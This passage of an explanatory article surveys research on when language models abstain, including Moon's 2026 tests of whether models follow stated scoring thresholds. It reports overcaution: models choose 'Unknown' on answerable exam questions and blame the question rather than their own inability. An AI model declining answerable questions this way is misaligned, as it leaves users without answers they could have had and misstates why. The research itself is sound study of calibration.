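In many of these abstentions, the model may have wrongly concluded that the facts don't settle the answer. That conclusion can be correct in a deduction problem, and the original FLD and FOLIO sets include questions for which "Unknown" is the right answer. But a four-option exam question normally has a correct option. When Ling and colleagues prompted the models to explain their abstentions, the explanations attributed them to the question at least 94.6% of the time and to the model's own inability otherwise. This suggests that the models were misclassifying hard questions as unanswerable.

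When the researchers removed the "Unknown" option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had abstained on. If a model either knows the answer or guesses between two options, it knew about 32% of them, since 0.32 + 0.68/2 = 0.66. At 66% accuracy, abstaining was a mistake on average if the threshold for answering was 50%, but not if it was 80%.

#### How far abstention followed difficulty

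Abstention increased with difficulty. FLD problems need between one and 20 proof steps, and the number of steps had a rank correlation of 0.32 with abstention across the three models. But abstention could exceed 20% even on problems with one to three steps. The correlation also doesn't show whether abstention rises as fast as errors do, and the hard-easy effect is a reason to doubt that it does.

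A rise in abstention is therefore some evidence that a model responds to difficulty if the questions are all of one type, but not if the types differ. If a developer compared GPT-5.4-nano's abstention on four-option and true/false questions, the model would seem far more cautious on harder material, even though most of the change came from the type of question.

Part of the effect seems to come from training models to follow instructions. The two smallest Gemma 4 models chose "Unknown" more often with this training than without it, and were also more accurate. In the two largest, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, the gap in abstention nearly disappeared. Ling and colleagues suggest that training leads models to conflate questions that have no answer with questions that are just too hard, because "I don't know" earns the same approval for both.

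### Whether models follow a stated scoring rule

A developer can also tell a model how much confidence an answer requires. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested prompts that set a score of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. Answering then has the higher expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds t, so a model that follows the rule should abstain more as t rises.

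The main tests used four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training, on short factual questions. Some prompts included an extra instruction to reply with only the answer or with "I abstain". The table shows average abstention rates for these 12 versions, along with rates for four other models.

| Model | Rule only, t = 0.5 | Rule only, t = 0.9 | With extra line, t = 0.5 | With extra line, t = 0.9 |
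|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 versions | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 59% | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66% | 66% | 79% | 80% |

The extra line changed behaviour greatly, while the threshold had almost no effect. Abstention had little room to rise from 93%, but Phi-4 had plenty of room and still abstained only about 3 percentage points more at the stricter threshold. Without the extra line, the 12 versions abstained less, on average, at the stricter threshold.

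Individual decisions were inconsistent too. If a model's confidence in an answer stays the same, it should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. The 12 versions did this on an average of 13.5% of the questions, and one did it on 40%.

Moon tested whether poor confidence estimates were to blame by telling the models the probability that a candidate answer was right and asking whether to give it or abstain. The 12 versions averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31, but the table shows that this ability hardly affected their decisions about their own answers.

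These models were small, and larger ones may follow such rules better. Moon cites an earlier test by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models did abstain more as the threshold t rose. All four still answered too often, and at t = 0.75 and 0.9 they scored worse than a model that always abstains.

A high abstention rate on hard questions may come entirely from the prompt. Abstention is a sign of difficulty only if the model abstains less on easy questions under the same prompt, and if it would get most of the declined questions wrong.

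#### A threshold outside the model

Moon also applied the threshold outside the model, using the probability the model gave when asked whether its own answer was correct. After recalibration on labels from the same questions, average coverage fell as intended, from 46% at t = 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9.

The result was worse when the calibration questions came from another dataset. When the external threshold was calibrated on TriviaQA and applied to PopQA, which has many obscure subjects, it accepted 29% of the answers at t = 0.75 and scored lower than always abstaining. When it was calibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, it rejected too many answers. Salem and colleagues' thresholds also accepted too many answers or too few when moved between easy and hard questions.

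#### Training on two thresholds

Fine-tuning taught one model to abstain, but not to adjust correctly to a new threshold. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on trivia questions, with the abstention rule stated at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered 31% of new questions at 0.5. It should have answered more at 0.3, a more lenient threshold absent from training, but it answered only 17%.

A second version, trained at four thresholds, did answer fewer questions as t rose, from 64% at 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But both versions almost stopped abstaining when the prompt also asked them to reply in a few words. At t = 0.75, this request raised the share of questions the first version answered from 1% to at least 93%, although the questions and the stated rule were the same.
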